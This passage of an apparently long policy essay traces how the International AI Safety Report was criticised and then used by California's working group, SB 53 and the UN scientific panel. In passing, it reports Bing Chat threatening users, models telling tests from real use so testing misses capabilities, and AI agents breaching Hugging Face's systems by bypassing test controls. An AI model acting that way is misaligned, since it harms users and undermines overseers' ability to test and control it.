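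The paper's historical argument draws on disputes over tobacco and fossil fuels. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer wrote that the science of global warming was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". Casper and colleagues quote both alongside a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing a Californian AI bill, and invite readers to guess which is which. They argue that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries promoted biased research, then cited the resulting doubt as a reason for delay. They see similar conditions in AI, where companies fund much of the research and choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for instance, never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant threatened users in 2023.

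The comparison is effective as a warning about motives but weaker as a guide to the evidence. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the doctor was resisting existing evidence. In early 2025 the evidence for several of the gravest AI risks was thin, so a person who asked for more could have been sincere.

Casper and colleagues also make a better argument that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Weak evidence can justify postponing substantive regulation, but it is a reason to adopt process regulation, which produces evidence. The paper lists 15 process measures, including registration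 of the most advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. When it came out, Britain and the United States each had only one fully in place, a government AI institute.

This weakens the evidence dilemma somewhat, because acting early need not be expensive. A reporting requirement costs little if the risk never appears, and it helps with a problem that the 2025 report itself identifies: companies know far more about their systems than governments do. Casper and colleagues answer the objection about cost by noting that leading developers had already promised to do much of this voluntarily, but they don't estimate the cost to smaller developers.

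The dilemma remains for irreversible decisions, such as releasing an open-weight model. A government may learn more about the model beforehand from reports and registers, but someone still has to decide how much evidence of danger is enough to block the release.

### Synthesis without consensus

Rishi Bommasani of Stanford belonged to the report's writing group and was the first author of *A Path*. His paper *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) distinguishes producing evidence from synthesising it, and both from forming consensus, in which experts work through their disagreements to reach a shared position. He calls the report the best evidence synthesis available for AI policy and wants it to remain so. His criticism is that it can record existing agreement but has no procedure for creating more. He proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, work to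 build consensus, starting with a working group, debates and surveys. Although he helped write the report, he describes it as having "the endorsement of 30 nations", which mistakes their nominations for approval.

His model is the IPCC. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau chooses authors from them for their expertise and for a balance of regions, genders and disciplines. The authors meet repeatedly and try to reach agreement through discussion, without voting. When they cannot agree, they express the uncertainty in standard terms that correspond to numerical probability ranges. Outside experts review the drafts over several rounds. Governments then edit the summary line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misstates the science.

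The AI report had outside reviewers too, but Bengio chose the writers and had the final say. It describes disagreement in everyday language. On loss of control, for example, it attributes each view to "some" experts, so a minister cannot tell how many hold it.

Bommasani acknowledges that the IPCC's method also has a drawback, which is that authors who need to agree tend to focus on expected outcomes they can quantify and may play down extreme ones. Extreme risks are where AI experts disagree most, so an IPCC-style report on AI might have covered them less. It would also have been slow to produce. The IPCC has completed six assessments in 37 years, while OpenAI's o3 results made parts of the AI report out of date before it was published.

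Speed is also the report's reason for including work without peer review, which Bommasani mentions in a footnote. The 2025 report acknowledges this and lists what its writers looked for instead, such as original findings, clear methods, honest limitations and fair treatment of objections. It relies on its writers' judgement, whereas reviewers in public health score evidence on a formal scale. However, a strict rule would have excluded many of the newest results, which companies often publish themselves. Bengio and colleagues mark such sources with an asterisk in the *Second Key Update*, so readers can at least see which evidence came from industry.

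Bommasani cites marginal risk as proof that experts can reach consensus, because those who disagree about the level of risk have agreed on how to judge it. This is real but modest progress. Casado accepted the same standard and concluded that governments should wait.

### Too much catastrophe, or too little about everyone else

Sceptics of catastrophic risk made their general case before the report came out. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was probably the best known. He favoured open development and, according to OpenUK, supported the launch of ROOST in Paris, though this wasn't a reply to the report. In their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, which Casper and colleagues quote, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimating the probability of catastrophe from highly advanced AI is "not meaningful", because there are no past data to calibrate a prediction. Both then contributed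 to the report, Kapoor as a writer and Narayanan as a senior adviser.

Their argument does little to weaken the 2025 report, because the report gave no numerical probability for loss of control. A sceptic could still object that devoting a full chapter to the scenario lends it credibility. That objection is weaker now than in January 2025, given the UN panel's 2026 findings on the Hugging Face breach.

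Critics on the other side wanted more attention to harms that already exist. Most who spoke up in Paris, including David Leslie, were criticising the summit's statement rather than the report. The Irish complaint about human rights concerned only drafts of the report.

The published report doesn't seem to focus mainly on catastrophe. Its longest chapter on any single risk, at about eleven pages, covers the environment. Loss of control gets about ten pages, effects on jobs nine, bias eight and market concentration five. The report describes how bias can lead to unequal allocation of resources, and says that newer studies had found subtler forms of bias. It says widespread job losses are possible, but that many economists expect new work to offset them partly or even completely. On market concentration, it warns that if hospitals and banks all rely on a few systems, a single fault could disrupt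 them all at once.

The International AI Safety Report leaves out some present harms. It covers only general-purpose AI, so it excludes specialised systems, even though it acknowledges that these can cause biased hiring decisions and harmful medical recommendations. It also excludes autonomous weapons. The stated reason was that general-purpose AI had advanced fastest and its risks were less well understood. That is a sensible way to divide up the research, but it won't satisfy people harmed by specialised systems.

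The complaint about poorer countries has the most support in the report itself. The chapter on the research gap between countries is about four pages long, among the shortest on any risk. It attributes much of the gap to unequal access to expensive computing power, and warns that the rest of the world could come to depend on China and a few Western countries. Elsewhere, the report criticises safety tests that use only English and assume a Western setting.

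Casper and colleagues note that English-speaking men dominate AI research, and that Western work on fairness concentrates on race and gender, while India also has caste, religious conflict and 22 official languages to consider. A report that synthesizes this research can hardly avoid the same limitations. The report's panel had members from India, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Brazil and other developing countries, who could comment on drafts. But none of the 28 people in the writing group is listed at an institution in Africa, Latin America or South Asia.

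## Where later policy used the report

Policymakers used the report despite these disputes, and the best-documented case is California. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest AI models. He then asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, how the state should approach the technology instead. Their working group released a draft in March 2025 and a final report on 17 June.

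### What California took and what it added

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) "build directly upon" the 2025 report to survey AI's capabilities and risks. They mostly use the interim report's title, but their description of its 96 experts shows that they mean the full edition. They also describe the nominations correctly, which the British press release does not.

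The California group adopted the 2025 report's three classes of risk and its division between established harms and those with growing but unclear evidence. It quoted the passage on the evidence dilemma at length. It defined loss of control more loosely, however. The 2025 report uses the term for cases where people have no clear way to regain control, while the California version requires only that models operate "in harmful ways without the direct control of a human overseer", which would include much milder failures.

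Newsom had asked the California group for guidance, so it could recommend how to resolve the evidence dilemma, which Bengio's team could not. The group favoured measures that produce evidence. Companies would publish more about their models, outside researchers would get access to test them, whistleblowers would have legal protection, and a reporting system would collect harms that appear after release. These measures are close to the process regulation that Casper and colleagues had recommended a few months earlier.

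Both groups also cited the history of tobacco and fossil fuels, although Bommasani and colleagues said they did not mean to attribute the same motives to AI companies. They argued that evidence can include predictions and simulations as well as observed harm. For example, they wrote that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage.

The California group also gave marginal risk a bigger role. The 2025 report used the idea to judge releases of open-weight models. The group recommended it for foundation models in general, the large models on which many AI products run, and suggested comparing them with older technology such as search engines. On its own, this test can become a reason to wait, as it did for Casado, but it is harder to use that way when the same document proposes ways to measure the risk.

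The California group treated the 2025 report as a starting point and added several months of newer evidence. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In May Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The group concluded that the evidence on weapons and loss of control had grown since its March draft.

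The California report explicitly relies on the 2025 report, but the two are not independent. Rishi Bommasani, one of California's two lead writers, had belonged to the 2025 report's writing group. Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, one of Bengio's senior advisers, both reviewed the California draft. This overlap may explain why the California group knew the 2025 report so well, but it doesn't explain why the group called that report an effort "to forge expert consensus". Bommasani himself complained elsewhere that the 2025 report had no procedure for doing that.

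Scott Singer, the California report's other lead writer, joined the writing group for the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, and Cuéllar informally reviewed that edition.

### From the working group to SB 53

California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, came out of the same process. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for legislators that September, states that the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations", where "the report" is the working group's.

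Much of the bill matches the working group's recommendations. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenues above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and summarise their assessments when they release a new model. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Employees who assess or manage these risks get whistleblower protection. The working group had warned that thresholds would need to change with the technology, and the bill requires a state department to review them every year.

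The bill is weaker on independent testing. Legislators removed a requirement for outside audits starting in 2030, so large developers must disclose how much outside evaluators were involved but do not have to pass an audit. The bill also sets no standard for how safe a model must be. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic supported the bill, while two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it.

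Newsom or his staff very probably also took a phrase in his statement on signing the law from the working group, which had written that California could provide "a blueprint for well-balanced policies beyond its borders". In the statement, as quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom wrote of California's role in shaping "well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders" and described the law as a blueprint for other states.

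The link to the International AI Safety Report is less direct. The committee credits the working group in its synopsis but does not name the international report there or in its description of the bill. The bill's catastrophic risks cover help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes by AI without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade control. These resemble some of the gravest risks in the 2025 report, but legislators had tried to prevent catastrophic harm from AI in SB 1047 before that report existed.

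One clause seems to apply the idea of marginal risk. It exempts a developer from responsibility for information that a model provides if people could already find it elsewhere in much the same form. But the committee lists this exemption among the changes made to satisfy the bill's opponents, so it could owe more to lobbying than to either report. The documents do support an indirect influence, in which the international report shaped the California group's account of the risks and the group's recommendations shaped the law.

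### Key Updates and a narrower second edition

OpenAI's o3 results had overtaken the first edition before it came out, and the next edition was a year away, so Bengio's team started publishing Key Updates between editions. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview for the second edition's launch, quotes the team's explanation that AI was "advancing far too fast for a single annual report". The first update, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and what they meant for risk.

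Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the second edition, published in February 2026, to "emerging risks", which they define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. In his foreword, Bengio wrote that rigorous analysis of these risks was especially valuable because the uncertainty was high. He also wanted the report to complement other efforts, including the UN's new scientific panel on AI.

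The second edition's narrower scope excluded bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, which the longest risk chapter had covered in 2025. Market concentration and the research gap between countries no longer had their own chapters. The chapter on jobs remained, and the team added one on human autonomy. The first edition's table of contents was evidence against the charge that the report neglected present harms. The second edition is harder to defend on this point, although it still covers scams, fraud and sexual images made without consent.

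The choice is also in tension with Bengio's remark to Transformer at the launch that the media and the public paid too little attention to the use of AI to create monopolies or help politicians tighten their hold on power. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister who wrote one of the forewords, listed concentration of power among the edition's subjects, but the edition has no chapter devoted to it.

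Bengio's team also tried to be more specific about the future, using new scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. The first edition was vague about how likely its experts thought different outcomes were, and these additions partly address that.

According to Bengio and colleagues, much had changed in a year. AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes. Several companies had released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Companies had found criminals and state-associated groups using AI in real cyberattacks. Models were increasingly able to tell a test from real use, so testing before release could miss dangerous capabilities. Twelve companies had published or updated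 safety frameworks in 2025, and a few jurisdictions were starting to make such practices law.

These figures also became outdated quickly. The second edition put the number of people using leading AI systems each week at 700 million or more, and by July the UN panel put it at over a billion.

### The American absence

The United States commented on drafts of the second edition but declined to back it. The edition lists 29 countries, including China, as nominators, along with the EU, the OECD and the UN. Bengio's foreword mentions the international nominees but does not note the absence of an American one.

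The reason is unknown, and neither the list nor the forewords help explain it. The administration may have disliked something in the text, or it may have wanted to keep its distance from international work on AI safety, as Vance's speech in Paris suggests. The loss was more symbolic than practical, because nominees only advised.

The second edition had no American nominee, but American researchers and companies kept contributing. Bengio and colleagues list Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among its industry reviewers. They list no leading Chinese developer, not even Zhipu, which reviewed the first edition, although the second edition did have a Chinese nominee.

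### The summit in India

The second edition was better introduced to its summit than the first. Vaishnaw, whose government was hosting the AI Impact Summit that month, wrote a foreword that connected safety with inclusion and with fair access to data and computing power. He also highlighted "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises certain safeguards if its models reach a dangerous capability. In another foreword, Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, announced that the summit would showcase the report.

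Bengio told Transformer that he did not expect treaties, but that such meetings helped countries coordinate informally. Speaking as a researcher and not as the report's Chair, he added that growing evidence of risk made him more optimistic about an eventual international agreement. He compared this with how countries had managed nuclear risks.

On 20 February, apparently as part of the summit, Bengio discussed the report for an hour with Josephine Teo, a Singaporean minister, Alondra Nelson, one of the report's senior advisers, and Adam Beaumont, the director of Britain's AI Security Institute. According to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), Bengio named the rapid rise of autonomous agents when the moderator asked what had changed since 2025. He also stressed how much uncertainty remained.

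This was more prominent than the "back room" in Paris that Ó hÉigeartaigh described. But Bengio had also spoken alongside a Singaporean official in Paris, and a discussion of the report is not evidence that governments used it in their negotiations.

### The UN panel

The mandate for the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI predates the 2025 report, although the panel does similar work and Bengio co-chairs it. In September 2024, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, and UN background material lists creating the panel among the compact's commitments. An advisory body to the Secretary-General had proposed such a panel the same year. The General Assembly established it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. The members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate,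 as co-chairs in March.

The interim report may still have influenced the idea for the panel, as it came out four months before the Compact. Carnegie Endowment (2024) said the British-led project had accomplished a great deal in a short time, and argued that a shared scientific picture was an important first step towards collective action. But the United Nations' *FAQ* attributes the panel to the Compact and the advisory body, and does not mention the British project.

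The UN panel is more global than the report's writing group. The UN chose the panel's members from over 2,600 applicants in more than 140 countries, and they include people from Ethiopia, Uganda, Brazil, India and Saint Kitts and Nevis. Neither the first nor the second edition of the International AI Safety Report lists anyone in its writing group at an institution in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Panel members write in a personal capacity and are jointly responsible for the content, whereas Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the International AI Safety Report. The UN does not review or approve the panel's findings.

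Formally, the two projects divide the work by subject. Bengio's team covers emerging risks, while the panel assesses both opportunities and risks and deals with health, education, farming, culture and human rights. The panel's mandate excludes military AI, and its members consider chemical and biological misuse excluded too where it concerns the military.

In practice, the panel and Bengio's team both cover emerging risks. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published in July, covers cyberattacks, deception by AI models and the lack of reliable methods for controlling autonomous agents, all of which are central to the second edition. The second edition dropped some subjects partly to avoid overlap, but the panel covers many of the subjects that edition kept, as well as those it dropped.

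The panel's first report also draws on the series. It adopts the evidence dilemma, citing the second edition, and calls it "serious but not insurmountable". It cites the second edition again for the claim that society largely depends on developers' goodwill for assurance that AI is safe, and for the risk that criminals will misuse open models. Its references also include the first Key Update.

As in California, some of the same people worked on both the International AI Safety Report and the later policy document. Besides Bengio, the UN panel includes Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, who were senior advisers on the second edition. Balaraman Ravindran, another panel member, is probably the B. Ravindran listed as a contributor to Bengio's 2025 report. This overlap partly explains how the evidence dilemma reached the UN. Still, the panel describes its report as a broad consensus of all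 40 members, so the idea had to be acceptable well beyond Bengio's team.

In explaining why it was needed, the UN panel described other expert groups' assessments as valuable but limited by "geographical mandate, sectoral perspective or lack of continuity", without naming the International AI Safety Report. The United Nations similarly contrasts the panel with "one-off reports or time-limited initiatives". Neither description fits a report series with nominees from 29 countries, two full editions and updates in between. The UN makes a better case when it cites the panel's legal standing as a permanent body created by the General Assembly.

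### Who will continue the series

The panel's next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting on AI governance in New York in May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report* page. A UN office coordinates the panel's secretariat, with staff from two other UN agencies.

The International AI Safety Report has less secure institutional backing. The second edition's secretariat consisted of nine people at Britain's AI Security Institute and five at Mila, and the British Crown owns the copyright. Digital Watch reported that Bengio promised at the February session to keep supporting independent assessments of this kind. But by early December 2026, neither his team nor the British government appeared to have announced a third edition or a permanent host for the secretariat.

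The UN panel has begun to serve some of the purpose of the Key Updates. Its mandate allows it to publish short thematic briefs between annual reports. After AI agents breached Hugging Face's systems, the panel issued a warning, which IBTimes UK reported in September in *UN-Backed AI Panel Warns Safeguards Are 'Unravelling' After Agents Bypassed Test Controls* (2026).
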